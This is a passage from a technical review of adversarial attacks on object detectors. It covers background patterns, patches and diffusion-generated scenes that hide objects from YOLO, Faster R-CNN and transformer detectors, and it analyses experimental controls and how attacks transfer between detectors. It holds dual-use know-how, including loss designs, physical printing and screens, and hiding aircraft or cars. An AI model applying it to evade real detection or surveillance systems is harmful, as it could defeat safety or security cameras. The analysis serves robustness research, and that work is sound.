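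The deletion doesn't remove false detections elsewhere in the picture. Saha and colleagues also counted any box with a score of at least 0.005, so some objects the patch affected may have stayed in the output with low scores, ranked below other boxes. A detector with an ordinary threshold, such as 0.25, would discard them. In both cases the patch has weakened the detection of a real object without touching it.

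A separate test supports the role of the receptive field. When Saha and colleagues narrowed it by changing YOLOv2's later filters, a trained patch had no measurable effect, although the detector became less accurate on clean images.

Smaller patches were much less effective. A patch of 75 by 75 pixels reduced mAP to 66.79, and one of 50 by 50 only to 73.77. A universal patch for each class, optimised on half of the images and tested on the other half, reduced mAP from 76.85 to 56.24, almost exactly the same loss as with patches made for individual images. At 50 by 50 pixels, however, the universal patches had almost no effect.

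### Patches that compete for attention

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) designed an earlier attack, *DPatch*, to distract the detector so that it would find a patch and ignore everything else. They treated the patch as the only object in the image, gave it a box and a class label, and optimised its pixels to lower the detector's loss against that label. In their maps, candidate regions were spread across clean images but gathered around the patch when it was present.

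Liu and colleagues report that a 20-by-20-pixel patch labelled as a television reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 75.10 to 0.98. The effect varied widely with the label. Patches labelled as cows reduced mAP to 0.38, while those labelled as boats reduced it only to 33.50. For a patch without a target class, they state that mAP fell to 0 on both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, but their table lists 2.90 for Faster R-CNN, and the class scores for YOLO average 3.4.

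Distraction alone can't explain these results. A false television detection lowers only the score for televisions, yet the scores for bicycles and birds fell from 80.20 and 77.60 to zero. The detector must have missed, misplaced or mislabelled the real objects in those classes. So a patch designed to attract detections can also suppress others, at least under the conditions of this experiment.

Lee and Kolter (2019) argue in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that those conditions were unrealistic because Liu and colleagues never restricted the patch to valid colours. Its pixels could be brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer or screen could reproduce. In their tests, the DPatch method reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4 on clean COCO images to 9.21 with unrestricted pixel values, but only to 39.6 with valid colours.

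Unrestricted pixel values may also explain why location made little difference to DPatch. A patch labelled as a bicycle reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 25.14 when the patch was fixed in a corner and to 25.51 when it was placed at random. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' observation that the effect falls with distance. But if a pixel has a thousandth of the influence of a nearer one, changing it a thousand times as much can compensate, as long as the response stays roughly linear.

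Lee and Kolter suggest that DPatch is weak with valid colours because of its loss. The patch lies within one cell of the detector's grid, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, also reporting the real objects adds little to the loss. In their tests, the detector often detected the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else.

Their own method instead raises the loss against the correct labels, so every cell that contains part of a real object contributes. With valid colours, this reduced YOLOv3 from 55.4 to 13.8 mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9 to 7.2 at a threshold of 0.5. (Their summary, a fall from 55.4 to single digits, combines the clean score at one threshold with the attacked score at another.)

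Lee and Kolter's patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 image and could land anywhere, including on top of an object, so their mAP result doesn't purely measure a background attack. They also kept the false detections at the patch when they computed mAP, and the patch attracted most of the region proposals. Their webcam test is better evidence of suppression, because a printed patch made YOLOv3 lose objects the patch didn't cover, though it had less influence on distant ones. When the patch was at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it failed on those that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence.

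### Detection transformers

All of these tests used convolutional detectors from 2018 or earlier. Detection transformers could respond differently, because attention has no built-in falloff with distance. A background patch might then remain effective farther from the object, but it would also share attention with every other part of the image.

Recent attacks show that these detectors are vulnerable to small perturbations in general. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) optimised a perturbation to disrupt the attention of locations inside detected boxes. One version pushed each of these locations to attend equally to the whole image, so all of them received the same averaged information. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels, this reduced DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP, while random noise with the same limit left it at 39.9. Another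 version, which reversed the order of the attention weights, reduced the newer detection transformer DINO, with a Swin-L backbone, from 56.8 to 1.44 mAP.

The attacks by Jayasundara and colleagues and by Yahn and colleagues, whose attack on DETR used the same budget, both change pixels throughout the image, including those of the objects, so neither isolates the effect of the background. The attack on attention disrupts the flow of information from an object's surroundings to its location, but it may do so mainly by altering the object's own features. Repeating either experiment with a background mask would take one extra multiplication per step and show how much of the damage the background alone can cause.

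## Replacing the whole background with an optimised pattern

Faint perturbations leave the scene behind an object recognisable. An attacker with no need to hide the change can discard the scene and put an optimised pattern in its place. The pattern behind the cola bottle came from an attack of this kind, in which Lian and colleagues build each adversarial image as:

x* = x ⊙ M_obj + P ⊙ M_bg

Here x is the original image and P is the pattern. The mask M_obj is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, and M_bg is the reverse. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values (0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1) and an object covers the middle two. If the pattern has the values (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) in the same places, the adversarial row is (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3).

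The result does not depend on the original background values, 0.2 and 0.1, so the perturbation is not restricted to a small budget. The only limit is that the values of P must lie between 0 and 1. A faint change would be of little use in front of a camera, because the camera would blur it or hide it in noise.

Lian and colleagues optimise a single P over the COCO training images and test it on the validation images. At each step, they compose a batch of images with the current P and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to P. For one image this gradient is M_bg ⊙ ∇L(x*), which is zero wherever an object covers the pattern. Because objects in COCO appear in many places, each part of the pattern changes at some steps and stays fixed at others. Lian and colleagues compare this to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step.

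### Confidence, box size and smoothness

The optimisation lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_conf + λ · L_box + η · L_smooth

The weights λ and η are 0.01 and 9. Lian and colleagues compute the confidence loss, L_conf, by averaging the scores of detected objects within each class and then averaging across classes. If the detector detects nine people at 0.9 each and one dog at 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Lowering the dog's score by 0.1 then helps the attack as much as lowering all nine people's scores by 0.1, so a common class can't dominate the pattern.

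The box loss, L_box, multiplies the sum of each box's width and height by its confidence, then averages the results over all boxes. The attack can lower this loss by shrinking a box or by reducing its confidence. A box with 70% of the true width and height, centred on the same point, has an intersection over union of 0.49 with the true box, so it counts as a miss at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The smoothness loss, L_smooth, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours contributes 1, while the same rise in ten equal steps contributes 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The optimisation therefore favours gradual transitions, which a camera can capture. Lian and colleagues noticed that some patterns came out only half smooth, and introduced a "bi-directional" version of the loss to fix this. As printed, the new version adds (a − b)² to (b − a)² for neighbouring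 pixels a and b. These terms are equal, so the new loss is exactly twice the old one, and doubling η would have had the same effect.

The method applies simulated lighting and camera noise to the pattern P before composing each image, so a pattern that works only at one brightness does badly during optimisation.

### The convergence theorem

Lian and colleagues prove that their optimisation converges under certain assumptions, mainly that the loss is a smooth function of P, its gradients are bounded, and the random choice of training images doesn't bias the gradient. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number, the smallest expected squared gradient length over the first T steps is at most a constant times log T/√T. The factor log T/√T is about 0.46 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 10,000.

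A small gradient means that slight changes to P hardly alter the loss, so the optimisation has settled. The theorem doesn't limit how high the loss may be at that point. If the detector ignored the background for all patterns close to P, the gradient would be exactly zero, but P would still hide nothing. The theorem also involves only one detector's loss, so it implies nothing about transfer to other detectors.

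The smoothness assumption is doubtful too, because the confidence loss covers only detected objects. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.25 finds two objects of one class, with scores of 0.9 and 0.26. Their average is 0.58. If the lower score drops to 0.24, that object is no longer counted and the average jumps to 0.9, which can't happen with a smooth function. Lian and colleagues also show curves in which the loss falls during optimisation, which is more direct evidence that the method works in practice.

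### From image files to a screen

On the COCO validation images, a pattern optimised against YOLOv5x lowered that detector's mAP from 0.689 to 0.261, a fall of 62% and the largest relative fall in the white-box tests. Patterns optimised against ten detectors outside the YOLO family, including RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, lowered those detectors' mAP by only 25% to 35%. Random noise in the background also lowers mAP, so only part of each fall is due to the optimisation.

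In the screen test, Lian and colleagues used a bottle of cola as the default object because it was easier to control than a person or a vehicle. The table compares the two tests for five detectors, each attacked with patterns optimised against that same detector.

| Detector | mAP, clean images | mAP, optimised pattern | Bottle found, clean footage | Bottle found, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
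| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.360 | 100% | 4.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 0.457 | 0.209 | 81.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.568 | 0.246 | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| YOLOv5m | 0.641 | 0.301 | 100% | 0% |
| YOLOv5l | 0.673 | 0.285 | 100% | 5.7% |

The attack seems stronger through a camera than in an image file, which is surprising because the attacker sets every pixel in the file exactly. Lian and colleagues found that most of the objects still detected in the digital tests stood among other objects, such as a phone in front of people, passengers in a bus or things scattered on a table. This may be because the mask in the composition formula preserves all the objects. A phone held against someone's chest still has a normal shirt around it, and the pattern begins only at the person's outline. The bottle, by contrast, stood alone with the pattern on every side.

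This explanation is plausible, but it comes from looking at examples. A proper test would sort objects by how much of their immediate surroundings belongs to other objects and compare detection rates. In any case, the screen experiments gave the attack an easy target, so their results probably overstate its effect in a crowded street.

Lian and colleagues also filmed other objects, with YOLOv5 as the detector. At the default threshold of 0.25, it never detected a banana, an orange or a cup. It detected an apple in 2.0% of frames, a person in 1.6% and a car in 4.5%. At a threshold of 0.15, these rates rose to 7.0%, 13.2% and 16.8%. At 30 frames per second, 4.5% is more than one detection a second, so a system that combines information across frames might still detect the car.

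The smoothness loss was essential on the screen. Without it, the detection rate was 57.3% at a threshold of 0.25 and 76.2% at 0.15, compared with zero at every threshold from 0.15 to 0.55 when the loss was used.

In a computer simulation, Lian and colleagues rotated a car through 360 degrees and ran YOLOv3 on one frame per degree. YOLOv3 found the car in none of the frames when the pattern was in the background, and in all of them when the pattern was on the car's surface. It found a person in 5% of frames with the pattern in the background and in 100% with the pattern on the person. The pattern therefore has to surround the object to work, although its failure on the car's surface is less surprising because it had been optimised only for placement outside objects.

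Lian and colleagues claimed in their 2024 abstract that the attack generalises across objects, models and tasks. The abstract of the journal version, *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, *Neural Networks*, January 2027 issue), limits the claim to objects and models.

### Aircraft on printed patterns

The background is unusually convenient to attack in overhead images because the ground lies directly beneath the object. In *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to hide aircraft from aerial detectors without covering them.

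They give several reasons for using the background when targets are small. A patch that fits on a small aircraft covers so few pixels that the camera may not capture its pattern, while a larger patch would cover the aircraft. A pattern around the aircraft can be as big as the aircraft and touch its outline without hiding any of it, and both size and closeness help the attack. The aircraft's shape also helps, because the wings and fuselage leave much of the surrounding box empty.

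To make a pattern, Lian and colleagues photograph a model aircraft on a black backdrop, cut out its outline and optimise only the pixels outside it. They then paste the square image, including the model aircraft, into aerial photographs. They place it beside each real aircraft rather than around it, because real aircraft differ in shape and angle and would not fit the cut-out exactly. The loss is the average objectness score of everything the detector finds, plus a smoothness term. Lowering this loss hides both the aircraft inside the square and those nearby. They also vary the squares' size, rotation, noise and lighting during optimisation.

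For the physical test, the team printed the patterns on a colour laser printer and put 18 aircraft models at 1:400 scale on them. They measured the average confidence, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. In a shorter report on the same attack, *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the white-box average fell from 0.904 to 0 for YOLOv5 and from 0.988 to 0 for the detector FreeAnchor. It fell from 0.998 to 0.022 for a detector based on the Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and from 0.996 to 0.264 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN missed 11 of the 18 aircraft completely but still found four with a confidence of at least 0.93.

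The longer study covers 20 detectors. About half, including SSD and RetinaNet, detected none of the aircraft when the pattern had been optimised against the detector being tested. Among the rest, the highest average confidence was 0.438, for VarifocalNet. These results don't show that printing strengthened the attack, although they look much stronger than the digital ones, where YOLOv5n kept an average precision of 0.508 relative to its detections on clean images. The digital test placed the pattern beside the aircraft instead of around them, and average precision is a different measure from confidence.

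Lian and colleagues replaced the printed squares with patches from APPA, an earlier attack on aerial detectors, using the same size and position. These patches barely changed the predictions, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered and that the squares did not work simply by covering the normal ground. However, they illustrate this with example images rather than detection rates.

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the same group, supports this interpretation. YOLOv5 ranked first against six of seven natural disturbances, including fog, rain and Gaussian noise, and second against the other, but it wasn't among the five most robust detectors against CBA. Its tolerance of ordinary image damage evidently didn't protect it from a pattern optimised against it.

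The attack also worked when Lian and colleagues changed the lighting and the camera angle, and no aircraft exceeded the 0.2 threshold. But the models were at 1:400 scale, which makes a 40-metre airliner 10 centimetres long. A full-size pattern would need to be about 40 metres on each side and keep its colours outdoors, and a satellite would photograph it through the atmosphere. A tabletop test can't show whether the pattern would work in these conditions.

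The smoothness term needs careful tuning. Lian and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 150 on SSD and chose 1.5. With too little smoothing, the pattern lost much of its effect when it was printed and photographed, while too much made it too simple to fool the detector.

In another tabletop attack, *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed objects of different classes on one universal background image. The average success rate was 74.9% against YOLOv3 and 67.8% against Faster R-CNN, at distances of 15 to 60 centimetres and angles from −90° to 90°. These rates are well below the near-total success on the cola bottle, though the objects, distances and measures of success differ.

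### Plausible scenes from image generators

An optimised pattern is easy for people to notice. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that strong patches also often stand out from the object and its surroundings because of their high contrast. An attacker could instead search for a background that looks like an ordinary scene but still causes errors.

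*ObjectCompose* replaces the background using a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. One network outlines the object and another writes a caption for the image. The diffusion model then repaints everything outside the outline. To make the new background adversarial, the method uses the gradient of a classifier's loss to adjust two of the diffusion model's inputs so that the loss rises. These inputs are the partly denoised image in compressed form and the numerical representation of the caption. The method does not limit the change to individual pixels, because the diffusion model keeps the background within the range of images it can produce.

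The average performance of classifiers dropped by 13.64% on ordinary generated backgrounds and by 68.71% on adversarial ones. The ImageNet test set contained 5,505 photographs, selected for objects with clear outlines. Detectors were more robust than classifiers to background changes. The adversarial backgrounds were optimised to increase a classifier's error, though, so this doesn't show how well a detector would withstand backgrounds optimised against its own loss.

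The 69% drop and the 62% fall in YOLOv5x's mAP aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and measures are different. In a white-box attack on a single image, the best unrestricted pattern should in principle be at least as strong as the best plausible scene, because any scene a generator can produce is also a possible set of background pixels. But a universal pattern has to work on thousands of images, while *ObjectCompose* optimises a scene for each one. A scene made for one photograph could therefore be a stronger attack than a universal pattern, and also less noticeable.

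Generated backgrounds can also cause errors without any adversarial optimisation. When *Consistency Beyond Contrast* changed backgrounds with GLIDE, an older generator, the edges around objects often came out blurry and extra objects appeared in the scene. Both can disturb a detector, so an experiment on adversarial scenes needs ordinary scenes from the same generator for comparison.

Strong optimisation can also distort the object. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, try to reduce this distortion by adding a "carrier", a second, less prominent object, to the background. Their method rescales the gradient to the same length at each step. If the gradient before rescaling has a length of 3 on the main object and 4 on the rest of the image, its total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the main object's part is 0.6 of the total. Adding a carrier with a gradient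 of length 12 raises the total to 13 and lowers this fraction to 0.23. The main object then changes less at each step, provided that the carrier leaves the other gradients unchanged.

This method isn't strictly a background attack, because it doesn't mask the gradient and can still change the main object. It also targets classifiers rather than detectors. In one version, the carrier belongs to the class that the attacker wants the classifier to report, so a picture of a dog might gain a small cat. A classifier that answers "cat" is then naming an object in the picture. For a detector, the cat would be a second object to find, and the attack would succeed only if the detector missed or mislabelled the dog.

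Diffusion models are already used to attack detectors, but often in ways other than generating a new background. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four diffusion-based attacks on detectors including YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR. These attacks produce patches or change the whole image, so they don't show how well a plausible background could fool a detector when the object is unchanged.

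### Who controls what lies behind an object

A background attack requires the attacker to control what the camera sees around the object. This is realistic for a shop display, a stage, or a parked aircraft whose owner also controls the ground beneath it. It is also realistic when a fixed camera faces a wall. Someone walking through a city can't control the background because it changes as they move.

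The camera's position matters whenever there is a gap between the object and the pattern. If the object is a distance D from the camera and the pattern is a distance d behind the object, moving the camera sideways by s shifts the point directly behind the object by s · d/D. With a bottle 2 metres from the camera and a screen half a metre behind it, moving the camera by 1 metre shifts this point by 25 centimetres. A large screen can cover this shift. For a car 20 metres away with a wall 5 metres behind it, moving the camera by 20 metres shifts the point by 5 metres, more than the length of most cars.

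The required size also grows with the gap between the object and the background. To extend a car's length beyond each end of a 4.5-metre car, the pattern would have to be 13.5 metres wide at the car's distance from the camera, or about 17 metres wide on the wall behind it. In the aerial attack the gap is almost zero, so the pattern stays around the aircraft as the camera moves overhead. The printed aircraft patterns are therefore more realistic than a screen behind a moving car, even though they would cover a very large area at full size.

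Distance makes the attack harder for two reasons. The pattern's details become too small for the camera to resolve, and more of the ordinary scene is visible around the pattern. The smoothness loss helps only with the first problem.

A screen stays visible in the dark but can look washed out in direct sun, while a print needs outside light to be seen and can pick up shadows and glare. Varying the lighting during optimisation makes the pattern more robust to some of these effects. Still, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes robustness under realistic conditions as a difficult problem for physical patches.

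An attacker could avoid some of the guesswork by optimising the pattern in the real scene. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) does this for patches on objects, and in one example made Faster R-CNN miss a cup. The same approach would suit a background screen, since the attacker can show a pattern, film the result, adjust the pattern and repeat. The attacker would still need gradients or repeated access to the detector's output, and the finished pattern might work only in the room where it was optimised.

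## Transfer between detectors and how to measure it

A pattern optimised against one detector may also hide an object from another, but an unfamiliar pattern behind an object can cause misses even without optimisation. A fair measurement of transfer has to separate these two effects, because a fall in accuracy on an unseen detector doesn't by itself show that the optimisation transferred.

### What counts as transfer

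A transferred attack fools a target model that the attacker did not use in any way to make it, even without access to its gradients. If an attacker tries ten patterns on the target and keeps the best one, the choice depends on the target's outputs, so the result overstates what the surrogate alone could have achieved. If an attacker optimises a pattern against two detectors, neither is an unseen target. Lian and colleagues do this in one version of their attack, which divides the background into a grid of 16 squares and optimises eight non-adjacent squares against one detector and the other eight against another. They report that this improves transfer considerably, but only the results on the remaining detectors can support that claim.

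Transfer to a new network is separate from universality, which means that a perturbation works on new images. Saha and colleagues' universal patches worked on new images, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because YOLOv2 was both the surrogate and the target. Conversely, a perturbation made for one photograph might fool five detectors and have no effect when added to another photograph.

The pattern in the cola experiment comes from COCO photographs and has to work on a new scene, through a camera, and sometimes on a new detector. If it fails on the new detector, the scene or the camera could be the cause. Running the surrogate on the same footage shows how much of the effect survives the change of scene and the camera.

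The remaining problem is the harm that any change to the background would do. Suppose A is the target's accuracy, for example its mAP, on clean images, on images with random noise in the background, or on images with a pattern made with another detector (a "foreign" pattern). The total fall then has two parts:

A_clean − A_foreign = (A_clean − A_noise) + (A_noise − A_foreign)

The first part estimates the effect of losing the normal background, and the second estimates what the optimisation adds. Dividing the second part by the corresponding figure for a white-box attack gives the transferred share:

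transferred share = (A_noise − A_foreign) / (A_noise − A_own)

Here A_own is the target's accuracy on a pattern optimised against the target itself. A share of 0 means the foreign pattern did no more harm than noise, and a share of 1 means it did as much harm as the white-box pattern. Values outside this range sometimes occur in practice.

### Controls for a fair test

Each term in the formula needs its own measurement. Clean images are necessary because detectors miss many objects even without an attack. An unoptimised change of the same size, in the same place, shows how much harm occurs without optimisation. The white-box result shows whether the pattern works on its own surrogate. If it fails there, it can't provide evidence about transfer. The measurement also needs several surrogates, because any one of them may produce unusually strong or weak patterns.

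Attack success rates can mislead without an unoptimised patch as a control. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested clothing patches designed to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street, and also tested plain white, grey and noise patches. Against YOLOv2, the white patch had a success rate of 17.0% when a correct box had to overlap the person by at least 0.5, 42.3% at a cut-off of 0.7, and 98.9% at 0.9. The white patch looked like a nearly perfect attack at 0.9 because few of the detector's boxes were accurate enough to count as correct at that cut-off.

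The attack success rate that Lian and colleagues use has a similar weakness because its baseline is clean images. A pattern made with YOLOv5x has a success rate of 23.6% against Cascade R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, but random noise reaches 19.2%, so most of the measured success is harm that noise also does.

### One pattern on two unseen detectors

Lian and colleagues ran digital experiments with all the necessary controls. They made patterns with 19 detectors, tested them across the same detectors on COCO images, and included random noise for comparison. The table gives their published mAP values at an overlap of 0.5 for YOLOv5x and Cascade R-CNN. The shares are calculated from these values with the formula above.

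| Background | YOLOv5x, mAP | YOLOv5x, transferred share | Cascade R-CNN, mAP | Cascade R-CNN, transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.689 | – | 0.594 | – |
| Random noise | 0.593 | 0% | 0.480 | 0% |
| Made with Faster R-CNN | 0.528 | 20% | 0.402 | 82% |
| Made with YOLOv5n | 0.565 | 8% | 0.429 | 54% |
| Made with YOLOv5l | 0.479 | 34% | 0.452 | 29% |
| Made with YOLOv5x | 0.261 | white-box | 0.454 | 27% |
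| Made with Cascade R-CNN | 0.508 | 26% | 0.385 | white-box |

The pattern made with Faster R-CNN lowers YOLOv5x's mAP by 0.161. Noise accounts for 0.096 of this and the optimisation for the remaining 0.065. The white-box pattern lowers mAP by 0.332 beyond noise, so the transferred share is 0.065/0.332, or about 20%. For Cascade R-CNN, the Faster R-CNN pattern lowers mAP by 0.078 beyond noise and the white-box pattern lowers it by 0.095, so the share is about 82%.

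The pattern thus does almost the same additional damage to both detectors. The shares differ because YOLOv5x is much more vulnerable to its own pattern than Cascade R-CNN is to its own. A low transferred share can result from either a weak foreign pattern or an exceptionally strong white-box attack. The additional damage is therefore the better measure of the threat from a black-box attack, while the share is more useful for studying how much can be learned about one network's weaknesses from another's gradients.

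The choice of surrogate also matters, and patterns do not reliably transfer better within a model family. YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x are the smallest and largest YOLOv5 models in the test, yet the pattern made with YOLOv5n was the weakest of all the foreign patterns on YOLOv5x. It was about twice as effective, by transferred share, as YOLOv5x's pattern on Cascade R-CNN. For the medium-sized YOLOv5m, the strongest foreign pattern came from VarifocalNet, which is outside the YOLO family. That pattern reduced mAP to 0.454, compared with 0.469 for the pattern made with YOLOv5l.

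Some transfer was nevertheless very common. On all five YOLOv5 models and on Cascade R-CNN, each of the 18 foreign patterns reduced mAP more than noise did. The difference was often small. For example, YOLOv5l's mAP was 0.571 with noise and 0.560 with YOLOv5n's pattern.

The pattern made with Cascade R-CNN did more damage to nine other detectors than each detector's own white-box pattern did. On the detector TOOD, mAP was 0.530 with noise, 0.463 with TOOD's own pattern and 0.427 with Cascade R-CNN's, which gives a transferred share of 154%. In principle, an attacker with TOOD's gradients could have found Cascade R-CNN's pattern or a better one. The optimisation against TOOD evidently settled on a poor solution, which the convergence theorem allows. For such detectors, the transferred share would be a fairer measure if it were calculated by dividing by the damage from the strongest known pattern,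 whichever detector produced it.

### Noise as a baseline

Splitting the damage into background loss and transferred optimisation relies on the rough assumption that a foreign pattern would be as harmful as noise without its optimisation. Plain colours also remove the scene, but they caused fewer misses than noise in *ContextShift*. If the baseline were plain grey instead of noise, and YOLOv5x had an mAP of 0.65 on it, the transferred share of Faster R-CNN's pattern would be 0.122/0.389, or 31% instead of 20%.

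The smoothness loss also gives the optimised patterns gradual transitions, whereas independent random pixels produce a sharp grain that may disturb a detector by itself. A closer control would cut the optimised pattern into squares and shuffle them, keeping its colours and most of its smoothness. However, some of the adversarial effect might survive inside the squares, so this control could overstate the harm from losing the background.

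Subtraction also can't show why the detector missed each object. Suppose noise hides 20 objects out of 100 and a foreign pattern hides 30. The difference is 10, so the optimisation appears responsible for a third of the pattern's misses. This is correct if the pattern would have hidden the same 20 objects without optimisation. But if a smooth, unoptimised pattern would have hidden none, the optimisation caused all 30 misses.

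The results also depend on the accuracy measure. Lian and colleagues repeated their digital tests with mAP averaged over overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. Noise lowered YOLOv5x's mAP only from 0.507 to 0.506, while Faster R-CNN's pattern lowered it to 0.439. Noise therefore accounts for almost none of the total fall in the averaged mAP, compared with 60% at a cut-off of 0.5.

The average stayed nearly constant while mAP at 0.5 fell by 0.096, so mAP at the stricter cut-offs must have risen slightly. Noise may make some objects harder to detect but their outlines easier to locate, because a cut-out object has a sharp edge against the noise. YOLOv5n's average rose from 0.280 on clean images to 0.312 on noise. Noise can evidently help and harm a detector at the same time, and the two effects partly cancel in a single score.

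The transferred share is much less sensitive to this choice. For Faster R-CNN's pattern, it changes from 20% to 22% on YOLOv5x and from 82% to 74% on Cascade R-CNN. For YOLOv5x's pattern, it changes from 27% to 23% on Cascade R-CNN. These comparisons are therefore fairly secure, but any estimate of the percentage of damage caused by background loss depends on how one measures accuracy.

### The bottle on the screen

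Transfer looks far stronger in the experiments with the LED screen. The table gives the share of frames in which five detectors found the cola bottle.

| Background on the screen | Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5m | YOLOv5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean footage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 43.3% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 92.7% | 85.3% |
| Made with SSD | 98.9% | 92.1% | 100% | 75.7% | 99.4% |
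| Made with Faster R-CNN | 13.8% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Made with Swin Transformer | 1.1% | 4.3% | 0% | 25.1% | 46.5% |
| Made with YOLOv3 | 37.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Made with YOLOv5n | 91.4% | 93.0% | 57.9% | 23.1% | 59.5% |
| Made with VarifocalNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

The pattern made with VarifocalNet as the surrogate hid the bottle completely from 14 of the 19 detectors. FreeAnchor still found it in 21.2% of frames, but no other detector found it in more than 3.2%. In the digital test, the same surrogate's pattern had a transferred share of only 18% on YOLOv5x.

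Raw detection rates can overstate transfer because noise alone can lower them. YOLOv3's pattern reduced Faster R-CNN's detection rate from 100% to 37.2%, but noise alone reduced it to 43.3%, so there is little sign that the optimisation helped. The same pattern reduced the detection rate of the detector based on the Swin Transformer to 2.3%. Noise barely affected that detector, so nearly the whole fall must come from the pattern's particular content.

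With SSD's pattern, by contrast, Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 98.9% of frames, more than twice as often as with noise, and YOLOv3 found it in every frame. Faster R-CNN also had a higher detection rate with patterns made with YOLOv5n, YOLOv5s, YOLOv5m and YOLOv5l than with noise. These patterns may have transferred poorly and, because they were smooth, disrupted detection less than noise did. A scrambled version of each pattern would have helped to test this.

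SSD's weakness as a detector may have contributed to the failure. It found the bottle in only 39.4% of clean frames and 9.3% of frames with noise. Even a weak pattern could hide the bottle from such a detector, so SSD's 0% detection rate on its own pattern isn't strong evidence that the pattern was effective.

One reason to be careful with the near-total transfer of the other patterns is that a detection rate can't fall below zero. At a threshold of 0.25, a foreign pattern that lowers the bottle's score to 0.24 and a white-box pattern that lowers it to 0.01 both give a rate of 0%. The transferred share is then 100%, although the white-box pattern is much stronger. Average confidence, including scores below the threshold, would show the difference.

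The other reason is that the results probably come from very little footage. The rates for clean footage all match whole numbers of frames out of 155, those for noise match frames out of 150, and those for SSD's pattern match frames out of 177. This suggests one clip of several seconds for each background. Neighbouring frames in a short clip are almost identical, so 150 of them carry far less information than 150 separate photographs. A slight change in the bottle's position or in a reflection between clips could change a rate considerably. Such a change is unlikely to explain a fall from 99.3% to 2.3%, but it might explain a difference between 43.3% and 37.2%.

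### The rendered car and person

In their computer simulation, Lian and colleagues used a plain grey backdrop as the clean condition, so the comparison measures only the effect of changing grey to the pattern, not the effect of removing the normal scene. The pattern that hid the car from YOLOv3 had almost no effect on three other detectors. At a threshold of 0.25, Faster R-CNN found the car in 97.2% of frames, Cascade R-CNN in 98.1% and the Swin detector in all of them. All three had found it in every frame against grey.

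Lian and colleagues don't say which detector they used to make this pattern. Some of their captions use "victim model" for YOLOv3 and others for YOLOv5s, so the captions don't identify the detector. Only YOLOv3 failed to detect the car at all, which makes it the most likely surrogate. If so, YOLOv3's result is a white-box one and the others measure transfer.

Some transfer is visible at a higher threshold but not at the default one. The table gives detection rates for the car and the person against a grey background and against the pattern.

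| Detector and object | Grey, threshold 0.25 | Pattern, threshold 0.25 | Grey, threshold 0.55 | Pattern, threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, car | 90.3% | 80.3% | 83.9% | 25.3% |
| YOLOv5m, car | 100% | 85.3% | 100% | 45.0% |
| YOLOv5x, car | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5m, person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34.7% |
| YOLOv5x, person | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 51.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, car | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 95.0% |
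| Faster R-CNN, person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pattern often lowered the confidence of YOLOv5 models without pushing it below the default threshold of 0.25. YOLOv5m's detection rate for the person stayed at 100% at that threshold and fell to 34.7% at 0.55. SSD, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and the Swin detector found the person in every frame at all four thresholds tested. If YOLOv3 was the surrogate, the pattern transferred partially within the YOLO family and hardly at all outside it.

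This conflicts with the bottle experiment, in which YOLOv3's pattern reduced the Swin detector's detection rate from 99.3% on noise to 2.3%. The objects differ, and a large, clearly rendered car may provide enough evidence for detection regardless of its background. The patterns may also differ, or the camera may have contributed to the misses. Testing one object in one scene is not enough to establish how well a pattern transfers between two detectors.

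Lian and colleagues also show examples in which background patterns disturb models for other tasks, including image classifiers, segmentation models that outline objects, and a model that estimates a person's pose. One example uses a classifier on the commercial platform Baidu AI. The classifier's parameters are not public, so this is closer to a real black-box attack than a test on a downloaded detector. But the examples compare clean and adversarial backgrounds with no error rates or results for noise, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the optimisation.

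### Faint patches and the gap between detector types

Older experiments with faint patches showed much less transfer. In 2018, Li and colleagues made background patches with each of eight detectors and tested them on the other seven. The table gives mAP (0 to 100) at an overlap of 0.5 for five of the detectors.

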